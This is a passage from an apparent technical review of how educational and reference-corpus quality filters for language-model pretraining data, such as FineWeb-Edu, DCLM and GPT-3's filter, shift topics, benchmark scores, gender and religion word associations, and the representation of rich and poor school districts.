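Academic writing grows 3.6-fold even though Hugging Face aimed its prompt at school-level material to avoid favouring research papers. The large gain for knowledge articles is consistent with an experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, in which rewriting a page in a neutral, encyclopaedic style raised its score. Topic gains explain only part of the format gains, because the two kinds of label overlap very little in the unfiltered corpus.

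People without an editor or an institution mostly write in blogs, comment sections, user reviews and personal "about" pages. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's filters both count as state-of-the-art quality filters, but FineWeb-Edu's reduces these pages from 34% of the text to 21%, while DCLM's increases them to 40%. The increase is plausibly because DCLM's trusted set includes Reddit answers and chatbot conversations.

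The same kind of filter can also shift a topic's share in opposite directions when developers rebuild it for another language. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) describes an educational filter for Romanian web text that uses FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale and WebOrganizer's categories. Food and dining had a similar share of the unfiltered English and Romanian corpora, but the English filter reduced that share while the Romanian one increased it. The filtered Romanian text also had notably less science and mathematics than the filtered English text.

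The Romanian filter differed from FineWeb-Edu's in several ways, so it is hard to say what reversed the effect on food. Its ratings came from Google's Gemma 3 instead of Llama, its prompt was in Romanian, and its threshold was 3.5. Romanian food pages may also differ from English ones, perhaps with more recipes and fewer restaurant listings. The reversal still shows that educational filtering can shift topics differently than it did in FineWeb-Edu.

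### Choosing topics and choosing pages

A filter can improve a corpus by changing the proportions of different kinds of page, or by picking better pages of each kind. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues calculated how much of each filter's selection fell under each topic and format, then drew random pages from the unfiltered corpus in the same proportions. If the filter's selection was 15.8% science, so was the matching sample, but its science pages were not chosen by score. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 29 billion tokens of each version and tested each model on nine benchmarks.

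| Training data | Nine-task average | Share of gain | MMLU | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 51.6 | | 30.3 | |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2 | 100% | 34.3 | 100% |
| Its topic shares only | 52.4 | 29% | 32.5 | 55% |
| Its format shares only | 52.5 | 33% | 32.8 | 63% |
| Its topic and format shares | 53.8 | 84% | 33.2 | 73% |
| DCLM's filter | 55.1 | 100% | 33.4 | 100% |
| Its topic and format shares | 52.8 | 35% | 32.0 | 56% |

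Random pages in the right proportions thus gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain. This figure is imprecise because the whole gain is only 2.6 points, and a chance variation of 0.3 points in one model's score would change it by about 12 percentage points. The contrast with DCLM's filter is large enough to be more convincing. The proportions account for only about a third of DCLM's gain, so that filter seems to depend more on which pages it picks within each category.

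Much of what FineWeb-Edu treats as "quality" is a preference for subjects and kinds of page that suit the benchmarks. A randomly chosen knowledge article about biology is more useful than a carefully chosen football report to a model that will be tested on science questions, even though it is no better written. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* gives a more direct example. Of the trusted sets tried for reference-corpus filters, a set of ARC's easier questions gave the best results on those questions.

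The classifier's choice of individual pages also has some value. In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues fixed the proportions of topics and formats in advance. Random pages in those proportions gave an average of 54.6, while pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier preferred, in the same proportions, gave 56.2. The categories also partly reflect quality. One format is spam and advertising, which FineWeb-Edu's filter cuts from 2.2% to 0.5%, and the definition of a knowledge article requires a reputable source. But no category covers spelling or factual accuracy, so an imitation based on topic and format cannot reproduce any selection for them.

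The filter also substantially changes which pages are kept within each category, an effect that barely shows in the benchmark average. Wettig and colleagues measured how well each model predicted held-out unfiltered text. Perplexity (lower is better) was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 12.9 for the one trained on data matching FineWeb-Edu's category proportions, and 14.7 for the one trained on data selected by the filter itself. The change in proportions accounts for less than a third of the increase from 12.1 to 14.7. The rest must come from which blogs, articles and tutorials the classifier keeps within each category.

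This limits what we can infer from the 84% about social groups. When groups write about different things, changing the mix of topics also changes the mix of groups, and the imitation would reproduce that part of any skew. It would not reproduce a preference for one style or dialect among pages with the same topic and format. The 84% is a share of a benchmark gain, and the share of a social skew that comes from topics could be much higher or lower.

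### Why MMLU and HellaSwag call for different pages

Under FineWeb-Edu's filter, the MMLU score rose by four points, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday scenes, fell from 57.5 to 56.0. To find out which topics and formats improve each score, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random mixtures of topics, and did the same for formats. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to practice questions. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate that result from the mixture alone, and searched for the mixture with the best estimate. They limited each category to 6.5 times its original share so that they would not have to repeat pages.

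The best mixture for MMLU contained 26.3% science, close to the limit, and 14.0% health. It had three times the usual amount of history and almost no sports, social life or software. The best mixture for HellaSwag halved the share of science, doubled fashion and beauty, and raised home and hobbies from 5.9% to 16.5%, sports from 7.3% to 12.3%, and tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%.

The difference makes sense given what the tests measure. A model needs to have read the relevant facts to answer MMLU's exam questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how an ordinary scene continues, and pages about fitting a shelf or braiding hair describe everyday actions in a sensible order. FineWeb-Edu's filter halves the home and hobbies topic and removes most of fashion and sports, so it discards much of the material that helps with HellaSwag.

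*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, found the same conflict with larger models. The researchers selected pages that resembled a chosen benchmark's practice questions and trained 7-billion-parameter models on them. Selecting for HellaSwag alone gave 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, with the MMLU score not far above chance. Selecting for MMLU alone gave 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU. Selecting for ten benchmarks together gave 59.9 on HellaSwag and 48.9 on MMLU, close to the best on both.

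The Apple experiments also showed that filters with nearly equal results can keep quite different pages. A selection aimed at 39 other benchmarks scored almost the same as DCLM's filter on two separate groups of tests (65.0 against 64.8, and 46.4 against 46.3), yet only 32% of the pages in their top tenths were the same. A developer may therefore be quite free to choose a corpus with a different social makeup without lowering scores much, although the experiments didn't measure the makeup of any selection.

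### A separate cutoff for each kind of page

FineWeb-Edu applies a single threshold to every page, and a good guide to repotting plants usually scores lower than a mediocre page about photosynthesis. Wettig and colleagues instead set a token budget for each combination of topic and format, based on a mixture they had found to suit both MMLU and HellaSwag. They then filled each budget with the pages of that kind that the classifier scored highest. In effect, each combination got its own threshold, which was lower where the budget covered a larger share of the available pages.

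According to the published shares, the single threshold kept on average about 8% of home and hobbies text, and the new budgets allow about 28%. The share of health text kept falls from about 33% to 16%, so a health page now needs a higher score than before. The science budget would include over 90% of the science text in the corpus, so the classifier would reject very little of it.

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Nine-task average |
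|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| New mixture, random pages | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter, one threshold | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter, new mixture | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |

Resetting the mixture turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain of five points over unfiltered text and left the MMLU score almost unchanged. The average gain rose from 2.6 points to 4.6. Because the researchers had tuned the mixture to HellaSwag and MMLU, gains on those two tests are weaker evidence than gains on the others. Scores on the other seven tests were 1.6 points higher on average than with the single threshold, and only one fell slightly. DCLM's filter also improved with the same mixture, from 55.1 to 56.1, almost level with FineWeb-Edu's. Wettig and colleagues caution that their estimates of the best mixture come from relatively few small models and may not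 hold for much larger ones.

The Apple experiments suggest that larger models also do better with a milder filter overall. With Apple's method, it was best to keep the top 3% of the data for small training runs and about 30% for runs with a thousand times more computation. If educational filters follow the same trend, the short runs that Hugging Face used to set its threshold would have favoured a stricter cutoff than is best for a large model. If a filter keeps 30% of the data, no topic's share can grow more than about 3.3-fold.

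Separate cutoffs do not by themselves make a corpus more representative. The mixture tuned to MMLU and HellaSwag restores some home, sports and social-life text, but it cuts literature from 4.9% to 1.3% and religion from 4.8% to 3.2%, and leaves almost no user reviews or transcripts of speech. A developer could instead keep every topic at its share of the unfiltered corpus and use the classifier only to select pages within each topic. That would prevent demographic skew caused by the balance among these 24 topics, but not skew caused by finer subjects or style. The published results do not include such a mixture, so its effect on benchmark scores is unknown.

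## What happens to words for gender, religion and age

A filter that replaces fashion pages with history pages also changes which words appear alongside "woman" or "Muslim". Penedo and colleagues examined this in their FineWeb paper by comparing random samples of about 10 billion tokens each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. They looked at eleven words for groups that English-speaking countries treat as sensitive or protected. The analysis covers text about these groups, regardless of who wrote it. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison since.

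### Counting eleven words

Penedo and colleagues converted all text to lower case and counted words for gender ("man", "woman" and "non-binary"), religion ("muslim", "christian", "jewish", "hindu", "buddhist" and "atheist") and age ("old" and "young"). They found that "man" was much more frequent than "woman" or "non-binary", and "christian" was much more frequent than any other religion word. They interpret this as over-representation of dominant social norms, a known feature of online text.

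The counts were published only as charts, without figures or any discussion of whether filtering widened or narrowed the gaps. Because the two samples are about the same size, dividing a word's count in the FineWeb-Edu sample by its count in the FineWeb sample would give its amplification ratio. If "man" and "woman" had the same ratio, the filter would not have contributed to the imbalance between them.

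Some counts are available outside the paper, in sets of FineWeb text sorted by group word that one of its authors, Margaret Mitchell, uploaded in June 2024. The set for "old" has 1.35 million rows, compared with 985,000 for "young", 97,300 for "jewish" and 1,940 for "non-binary". The sets for "man" and "woman" have only 2,900 and 1,360 rows, so they must be small excerpts. The file names refer to sentences, but a row could be a whole page, and there are no matching sets for FineWeb-Edu. The counts therefore show little more than that "non-binary" is very rare, and harm filters may make it rarer still in other corpora. The analysis notebook is also public, in *FineWebBiasAnalyses* under the user name meg, so other researchers could rerun the count and publish the figures.

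Penedo and colleagues also set no baseline for these counts, so it is unclear whether "christian" leads by too much. The word would probably lead in any representative sample of English, because Christianity is the largest religion in most English-speaking countries.

### Measuring association with TF-IDF

To find out which words go with each group word, Penedo and colleagues used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of a document. It multiplies the word's frequency in the document by a weight that is higher for words found in few documents. In a simple version,

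TF-IDF = (occurrences of the word ÷ words in the document) × ln(N ÷ n)

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a 200-word page uses "dating" and "time" four times each. If "dating" occurs in 10,000 of a million pages and "time" in 500,000, the page scores about 0.092 for "dating" and 0.014 for "time". The formula has several variants, and the paper does not specify which one it used, so its scores are comparable with one another but not with those of other studies.

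The method has five steps:

1. List every word that occurs at least twice in the sample.
2. Extract every page that contains a given group word, such as "jewish".
3. Compute the TF-IDF of each listed word that occurs on those pages.
4. Subtract an average from that score.
5. Keep the words with a result above zero.

Step 4 produces the association skew. Penedo and colleagues describe the average in that step as covering all the other words that occur with the group word, but their published numbers fit a different average, the same word's mean score across all the group words being compared. The skew of "dating" towards "jewish" is thus its score on pages with "jewish" minus its mean score for the six religion words. The paper also words step 5 loosely, referring to a TF-IDF above zero. That would exclude almost nothing, whereas the tables list words whose skew is above zero.

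Because the method works on whole pages, it can associate two words that have little to do with each other. If a page on a news site has an item about a woman's election followed by one about a police raid, the method would link "woman" with "police".

### The associations in both corpora

Penedo and colleagues published detailed score tables only for FineWeb. For FineWeb-Edu, they name some associated words in the text, but only for "man" and "woman".

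| Group word | Associated words in FineWeb | Associated words in FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| man | god, police, said, good | god; slightly: war, great, king |
| woman | said, women, police, life, love, dating, family | pregnancy, cancer, mother, children, family |
| non-binary | gender, trans, transgender, queer | not published |
| Religion words | dating, singles, online, sex, mature, girls | not published |
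| young | children, women, school | not published |
| old | mostly general words, such as just, new, like | not published |

Apart from the skew of group words towards themselves, the strongest skews in FineWeb link religion to online dating. Pages that contain "jewish" score 0.212 for "dating" and 0.128 for "jewish". "Dating" also outscores the religion word on pages with "christian", "muslim" and "hindu". This is probably because dating sites produce many similar pages for each religion and repeat the same few words on them. TF-IDF gives repeated words higher scores, so a minority of such pages could raise the score for all pages that contain "jewish". The lists also include other dating-site words, such as "personals", "chat" and "meet".

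This also changes how to read the link between religion words and "women". Penedo and colleagues note slight skews towards "women" for "muslim", "jewish", "hindu" and "buddhist". All four also skew towards "men", by 0.001 to 0.011, as expected on pages where men and women look for partners. "Girl" and "sex" skew most towards "muslim", by 0.005 and 0.007, which is harder to explain by ordinary matchmaking.

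"Atheist" has quite different neighbours, led by "god", "religion", "religious" and "church", then "people" and "think", which suggests that it appears on pages where people argue about religion. "Hindu" is associated with "indian" and, like "buddhist", with "essay", perhaps because of sites that sell essays to students.

For age, "women" scores 0.011 on pages with "young" and 0.006 on pages with "old". Penedo and colleagues link this to a tendency in English-speaking societies to infantilise women and focus on their youth. "Man" also scores higher on pages with "young", but the gap is smaller (0.010 against 0.008).

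### How the comparison set changes the result

The scores for "dating" show how much a skew depends on which group words the researcher compares. The six scores average about 0.143, so "jewish" has a skew of 0.212 − 0.143 = 0.069. But "atheist" scores only 0.009, and without it the average rises to 0.169 and the skew for "jewish" drops to 0.043. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other religion words, based on the paper's rounded scores.

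| Group word | Score for "dating" | Published skew | Skew without "atheist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| jewish | 0.212 | +0.069 | +0.043 |
| christian | 0.192 | +0.049 | +0.023 |
| muslim | 0.164 | +0.021 | −0.005 |
| hindu | 0.146 | +0.004 | −0.023 |
| buddhist | 0.133 | −0.009 | −0.036 |
| atheist | 0.009 | −0.134 | |

"Muslim" leans towards dating when "atheist" is in the set and very slightly away from it when "atheist" is removed, even though the pages are the same. Removing "atheist" lowers every other skew by 0.027, which is the distance between the old average and the score for "atheist", divided by five, the number of words that remain. The gaps between group words do not depend on the set, so claims about these gaps are safer than claims that a single word is skewed. For example, "jewish" scores 0.020 higher than "christian" in either case.

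Leaving out "atheist" would not correct the measure. Atheists are a reasonable group to compare with religious believers, and the low score for "dating" on their pages is a fact about the web. But skews always add up to zero across the set, so if the scores differ at all, at least one group word must have a positive skew. If every religion word had an equally high score for "dating", the method would report no skew, even though the corpus linked all religions with dating.

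The gender results have the same problem. "Said" scores 0.022 on pages with "man" and 0.022 on pages with "woman", yet it appears among the associations of both because it scores only 0.011 with "non-binary". "Police" is similar, at 0.014 for "man", 0.012 for "woman" and 0.003 for "non-binary". Between "man" and "woman" alone, "said" has no skew, while "police" and "god" skew towards "man" by 0.001 and 0.003. So although "man" and "woman" have separate lists, there is little evidence in FineWeb that these words are associated more with one than the other.

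### Whether filtering removed a skew or replaced it

Penedo and colleagues conclude that the associations in FineWeb-Edu are less tied to intimacy than those in FineWeb and closer to what one would expect from educational pages on history and health. The words they name for "woman" are consistent with this, since they no longer include "dating" and "love" and now include "pregnancy" and "cancer".

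Most of the words that left or joined the two lists match topics whose share of the corpus also fell or rose after filtering. According to the chart of topic clusters published with the *FineWeb Datasheet*, the dating and relationships cluster fell by 0.5 percentage points and the crime and police cluster by 1.2. The medicine and biology cluster rose by 1.8 points, the royalty cluster by 1.2, and the war cluster by 0.9.

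TF-IDF weighting makes the change more convincing if the researchers computed the weights separately for each corpus. A word that becomes more common gets a lower weight, so "pregnancy" had to occur considerably more often on pages with "woman" to rise up the list. "Dating" presumably became rarer and got a higher weight, which should have helped it stay on the list.

The claim about intimacy is still only partly supported. The large intimacy skews in FineWeb are for religion words, and the paper gives no religion associations for FineWeb-Edu. For "woman", the skew towards "dating" in FineWeb was just 0.002, about a thirty-fifth of the skew for "jewish". That tiny skew has probably gone in FineWeb-Edu, but the published evidence doesn't show what happened to the large ones. They probably shrank too, since a page of dating advertisements is unlikely to earn an educational score of 3. Checking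 this would require running the same analysis on the filtered sample and publishing the tables.

In the filtered lists, "woman" goes with motherhood, family and illness, while "man" goes with God, war and kings. Traditional gender roles are easier to see here than in the FineWeb lists, where both words went with "said" and "police". On this evidence, filtering has replaced one set of gender associations with another. Penedo and colleagues give no scores for FineWeb-Edu and describe some of the links with "man" only as slight, so it is unknown whether the new associations are stronger.

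Even if no single page contains a stereotype, a corpus can present women mostly as mothers and patients, and a model learns from the whole corpus. The new associations can still be defended as accurate, since nearly everyone who becomes pregnant is a woman, kings are men, and a health page about breast cancer has good reason to use the word "woman". Testing whether FineWeb-Edu presents women this way would require looking at words for which biology gives no reason to expect a difference between women and men, such as "scientist", "lawyer" or "nurse". The published lists for FineWeb-Edu include no occupation except "king".

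A change in the mix of topics could also produce the new associations, even if pages on each topic portrayed women the same way as before. Suppose that 8% of the pages containing "woman" are about health, and that "pregnancy" scores 0.10 on those pages and 0.005 on the rest. The average is then about 0.013. In the experiment by Wettig and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's filter increased the share of health text 2.2-fold. If it did the same to pages containing "woman", health would make up 17.6% of them and the average would rise to 0.022. A researcher could test this explanation by measuring the associations separately within each topic.

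### What the word "man" refers to

TF-IDF does not distinguish between the meanings of "man", which can refer to a male adult or to humanity in general, or serve as an interjection, as in "oh man". Older religious and philosophical prose often uses it for humanity, as in "the relation between man and God". Filtering increases the corpus's share of text on history and religion, so this general sense has probably become more common. Some of the link between "man" and "god" may therefore come from uses that refer to humanity rather than to men. The general sense also adds to the count of "man", while "woman" has no comparable sense.

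"Old" is even less specific. It applies to houses, jokes and software as well as to people, which explains why its associated words are so general. "Christian" is also a common first name, so a sentence about an actor called Christian counts towards the religion. Lower-casing the text makes no difference, because writers capitalise both the name and the religion.

The word list is also short. It omits "he" and "she", the plurals "men" and "women", and other gendered words such as "mother" and "king". Omitting "women" may matter most, because health pages often discuss "pregnant women" without using the singular. The religion list has no "islam", "jew" or "catholic", so a page about a Catholic parish might not count as Christian. Wider lists are practical. For their audit of harm filters, Stranisci and colleagues took gender terms from the public database Wikidata, and after dropping ambiguous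 and rare terms they still had 70,925 sentences in five gender categories, from a sample of 102,727 pages.

The tables also leave out rare words. Their lowest scores for each group word are around 0.01, so an insult or political accusation that occurs on only a small fraction of pages would not appear. For instance, the table for "muslim" contains no words about terrorism, but FineWeb could still contain them at a lower level.

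Penedo and colleagues give no significance tests or margins of error, and many of the skews they list are only 0.001 or 0.002. Differences this small may not be due to chance when a group word appears on hundreds of thousands of pages, but a few unusual websites could produce them for a rare word like "non-binary". A test that treats each page as independent would be misleading, because a dating site with thousands of near-identical pages is a single source. Resampling whole websites instead of pages would give a fairer margin of error.

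The researchers call the biases for gender, religion and age "not strong". The *FineWeb Datasheet* describes disproportionate associations as "relatively low", with online dating the most notable exception.

### Related studies of other corpora

The link between men and war appeared in pretraining data before classifiers were used to filter it for educational quality. *The Pile* (2021) compared how often each word shared a sentence with "he" and with "she", and multiplied the difference by the square root of the word's frequency. Pronouns avoid the ambiguity of "man", and sentences are a closer context than whole pages. "Military" and "criminal" leaned strongly towards "he", while "married", "sexual" and "happy" leaned towards "she". The paper found no significant difference between the two pronouns in how positive or negative the surrounding words were.

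The closest follow-up to the FineWeb analysis is *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, by Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues from IBM (2025). They object that earlier studies of pretraining data, including the FineWeb paper, overlook regard, meaning whether a sentence presents a group positively, negatively or neutrally. They worked with 97 group words and English sentences from more than three million Common Crawl pages. A small classifier first removed sentences in which the word did not refer to a person of that group, such as those about Asian cuisine or a photographer named Christian. Another classifier labelled the regard of the remaining sentences.

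They compared two ways of ranking the words associated with 53 nationalities. The first used frequency alone, dividing a word's probability in sentences about one nationality by its average probability across all 53. The second also required the word to occur with a particular regard. They then checked both rankings against SeeGULL, an existing collection of national stereotypes. The 500 top-ranked words included 25% of the negative stereotypes and 16% of the positive ones when ranked by frequency alone, and 47% and 25% when regard was included.

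This suggests that a frequency-based analysis like the one for FineWeb misses many stereotypes. It also shows why the words in FineWeb-Edu are hard to interpret without their sentences. "King" might accompany praise of a man or an account of his crimes, and "cancer" might appear on a page about a woman who treats it. The IBM method has weaknesses too. Its frequency ratio also uses an average over a chosen set of groups, and its classifiers learned from a large language model's judgements. Human annotators only moderately agreed on whether a word referred to a group (scores of roughly 0.56 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 97 words do not cover age.

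Udagawa and colleagues also tried to reduce skews directly. They removed sentences with negative regard until these made up at most 1% of the sentences for each group. The probability of "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs fell to 46% of its earlier value, while neutral and positive associations stayed the same or rose slightly. An educational filter is far less selective, because it keeps or removes whole pages regardless of how they portray anyone. The researchers did not train a model on the balanced text, so the effect on a model's output is unknown.

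Word counts and occupational associations can also favor different genders. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined the examples used to fine-tune OLMo 3, an open model, after pretraining. They counted many gendered nouns and pronouns instead of a single pair, and found 7.7% more female words than male ones. But when they looked at mentions of 15 occupations in the same data, most were predominantly male. Even exact counts of "man" and "woman" in FineWeb-Edu would therefore not show whether its pages about scientists or lawyers mostly describe men.

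## School newspapers from rich and poor districts under GPT-3's filter

Word counts like those for FineWeb do not show whose writing a filter keeps. In December 2021, DeepMind explained in *Scaling Language Models* that it had avoided reference-corpus filters for MassiveText because they might favour one demographic or erase some dialects, but it gave no measurements. In January 2022, Gururangan, Card and colleagues published measurements in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, using articles from American high school newspapers to test the reference-corpus filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3. Because they tested that type of filter, their results don't directly describe later educational classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's.

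### Rebuilding GPT-3's filter

OpenAI never released its filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features of a text, to distinguish trusted sources from random web text. The trusted sources were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, an open copy of OpenAI's set of pages popular on Reddit. The random web text was 240 million words of Common Crawl from September 2019. The rebuilt filter gives each text a score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that it comes from the trusted sources. It correctly classified 92% of the texts held back from training.

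Gururangan and colleagues expected a social skew because a narrow set of people write and choose the trusted texts. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men and less often come from rural areas. Reddit's users are mostly male and young. In OpenWebText, 1% of the sites supply 75% of the documents.

How much a given score matters depends on how OpenAI used it. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus its score. With the distribution that OpenAI chose, this works out as

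chance of keeping a page = 1 ÷ (2 − score)⁹

OpenAI wanted to keep mostly high-scoring pages, but also a few that were unlike the trusted texts. A page that scores 1 always stays, one that scores 0.5 has a 2.6% chance of staying, and one that scores 0 has a 0.2% chance. Each extra hundredth of a point raises a page's chance by a relative 5% to 9%, so small differences in score can noticeably change what remains.

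### 910,000 student articles

School newspapers suit this test because they are the same kind of publication, written by students of similar age in places that differ widely in wealth. The researchers found 2,483 schools whose newspaper sites used the same WordPress template and collected 1.95 million articles from them. They kept high school articles from 2010 to 2019 and dropped photo and video pages and schools with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools across every state. They matched each school to federal education records and to census data for its ZIP code or county.

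The sample probably leaves out the poorest schools, which may have no newspaper site, and the richest, which may have their own publishing platforms. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the trends they found would continue in a fuller sample, but they could not check this.

### What predicts a school's average score

Several features of a place each correlate moderately with its school newspaper's average score. The correlation is 0.30 for the share of adults with a college degree, 0.27 for home values, −0.30 for the rural share of the population and −0.33 for the Republican vote share in 2016. These features also correlate with each other, since rural counties tend to have cheaper homes and fewer graduates. The researchers therefore used a regression on the 968 schools with sufficient data to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

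| Feature | Coefficient | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of county | −0.069 | 1 point lower for every 14 points more rural |
| Adults with a degree | 0.059 | 1 point higher for every 17 points more graduates |
| Median home value | 0.010 | 1 point higher for each doubling |
| Number of students | 0.006 | 0.6 points higher for each doubling |
| Public school | 0.015 | 1.5 points higher than a private school |

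A "point" is one hundredth of the 0-to-1 score scale. The student–teacher ratio and charter or magnet status made no significant difference.

Each of these effects is modest, as the researchers acknowledge, but they tend to occur together. Suppose one public school has 2,000 students and is in a county with no rural population, where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Another has 250 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. In the regression, the first school's predicted score is 13 points higher, with 5.5 points from location, 2.7 from education, 3 from home values and 1.8 from size. Under OpenAI's formula, a gap of that size can double an article's chance of staying in the corpus, from 0.6% at a score of 0.23 to 1.2% at 0.36.

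That calculation assumes that every article from a school gets the school's average score. But scores vary within a school, and the few highest-scoring articles would make up much of what the filter keeps. Gururangan and colleagues report scores but did not calculate how many articles the filter would keep from each kind of district, so their study gives no amplification ratios.

Together, the regression's features account for 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (R² = 0.14). They would presumably account for even less of the variation between single articles, because averaging hides the differences within a school. Gururangan and colleagues reply that any variation demographics can explain is notable, because the score depends entirely on the text. This is a good reason to take the association seriously, but a school's district would still be a poor predictor of its score.

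It is also unclear which feature of a place matters most. An appendix to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* adds racial makeup and party vote share in two further regressions. Home values are no longer significant in either, and the rural share is no longer significant in one. The evidence that the filter favours advantaged places is therefore stronger than the evidence that it favours wealthy ones in particular. The data also describe places rather than people. A student journalist in a poor district may come from a well-off family, and teachers edit some of the articles.

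### Subject, length and the word "I"

To find out which features of a text affect its score, the researchers ran a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, to estimate how much of each piece concerned each of ten topics. They also recorded each piece's length and pronouns.

Topic had by far the largest effect on an article's score. Compared with articles entirely about food, those entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher, those about sports scored 25 points higher, and those about Christmas and dresses scored 6 points lower. The 35-point gap is five times the gap between a wholly rural and a wholly urban county.

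Style and length also affected scores. A piece with a first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I" or "you", scored 5 points lower than one without, after allowing for topic and length. Third-person pronouns made no significant difference. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, more than the difference in scores between rural and urban counties.

The regression on schools does not control for article length or topic. If newspapers in wealthy suburbs run longer articles or more national politics, these differences could produce much of the demographic gap even if the filter does not penalize how rural students write. Rural papers may also print more sports, which could partly hide a real penalty. Comparing articles of the same length and topic from different districts would help settle the question, and the researchers had the data to do so.

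### Facts, essay grades and prizes

Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the filter's scores match people's ideas of good writing. They first scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With so many articles, any large difference would almost certainly have shown up.

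The researchers also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a widely used test of English for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades, at 0.12, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation. The essay question predicted the filter's scores much better. Essays scored well when the question was whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and worse when it was whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel question tends to prompt writing about personal experiences, which fits the lower scores of student opinion pieces that used "I" and "you".

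The scores of Pulitzer Prize-winning books depended heavily on genre. Nonfiction and novels scored higher than poetry and plays, which also scored below a collection of self-published novels.

These checks show that the score is a bad measure of accuracy, skill or literary merit. But OpenAI wanted the filter to raise the average quality of a crawl full of junk, and the checks don't show that it failed at this. They included no spam or broken pages, and even the unreliable news articles and weaker essays are coherent prose.

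### Language ideology

Gururangan and colleagues interpret their results using the sociolinguistic concept of a language ideology, a set of shared and often unspoken beliefs about language that people use to justify how they rank and use it. One example is the belief that the English of edited newspapers is inherently clearer or more correct than other varieties. The researchers argue that developers who train a filter to prefer text like Wikipedia, books and popular news build such a belief into the corpus, whether or not they hold it themselves.

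The researchers do not propose a neutral alternative, because they think none exists. Developers cannot collect a random sample of everything people write, so they have to select text, and every selection standard carries its own assumptions. Even the Pulitzer Prizes are not a neutral standard, since 84% of the winners since 1918 have been white and 84% have been men. The researchers conclude that the right text depends on the model's purpose and that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus". They ask developers to document what they include and why, and to seek out writing from under-represented groups.

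The argument is convincing as a case that quality scores are not neutral. It is weaker as a claim about how well a model trained on the corpus will work. A corpus that reflects particular values might still produce a model that works well for most purposes, and testing this requires training models.

### The case for measured usefulness

Many developers would say that they choose text by testing what makes the model better, not by ranking anyone's language. OpenAI justified its filter partly in this way, reporting that the filter helped models predict a range of text from outside the training data.

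Judged by model performance, GPT-3's filter was probably too strict. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from a similar filter, at settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of the crawl. On most tasks with a clear trend, scores rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. For GPT-3, OpenAI discarded about 98.7%, more than any setting Gao tested. Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide when people try too hard to maximise it. Stricter filtering also made text resembling novels and medical abstracts rarer, apparently because it was unlike the pages in the trusted set.

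OpenAI's choice of trusted texts did not do well in testing either. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM filter, compares filters with different trusted sets by training 7-billion-parameter models on the 10% of the same web text that each filter ranked highest. The scores are averages across 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Trusted set | Average score |
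|---|---|
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Chatbot conversations and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |

The least prestigious trusted set was thus the most successful. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, DCLM's filter also increased the share of blogs and comment sections. Developers could therefore get a capable model without adopting GPT-3's selection criteria. The comparison covered only benchmark scores, so it is unknown whether DCLM's filter also narrows the gap between rich and poor districts.

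The usefulness approach resembles the position of Gururangan and colleagues in that both make the right corpus depend on its purpose. *DsDm* (2024) reports that selecting text by its similarity to "high quality" sources can make models worse. It recommends choosing target tasks like those the model will face and selecting the data that most improves results on them. The value judgement then lies in the choice of tasks. A set of exam questions and common-sense puzzles would probably not show a loss in how well a model handles a rural teenager's writing, and the DCLM researchers say their tests should be extended to cover fairness. Gururangan and colleagues have not shown that such a loss occurred. They had no access to GPT-3's training data, so they make no claim about how the filter affected its behaviour.

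### No repeat with an educational classifier

No published study appears to have tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier, or any other educational classifier, on school newspapers. Repeating the test would require collecting the articles again. Gururangan and colleagues withheld them because many of the writers were minors, and released only each school's average score and demographic data. Later studies have used other texts. *AboutMe* (2024) applies the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, among others, to websites whose owners describe themselves, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, on African American Language.

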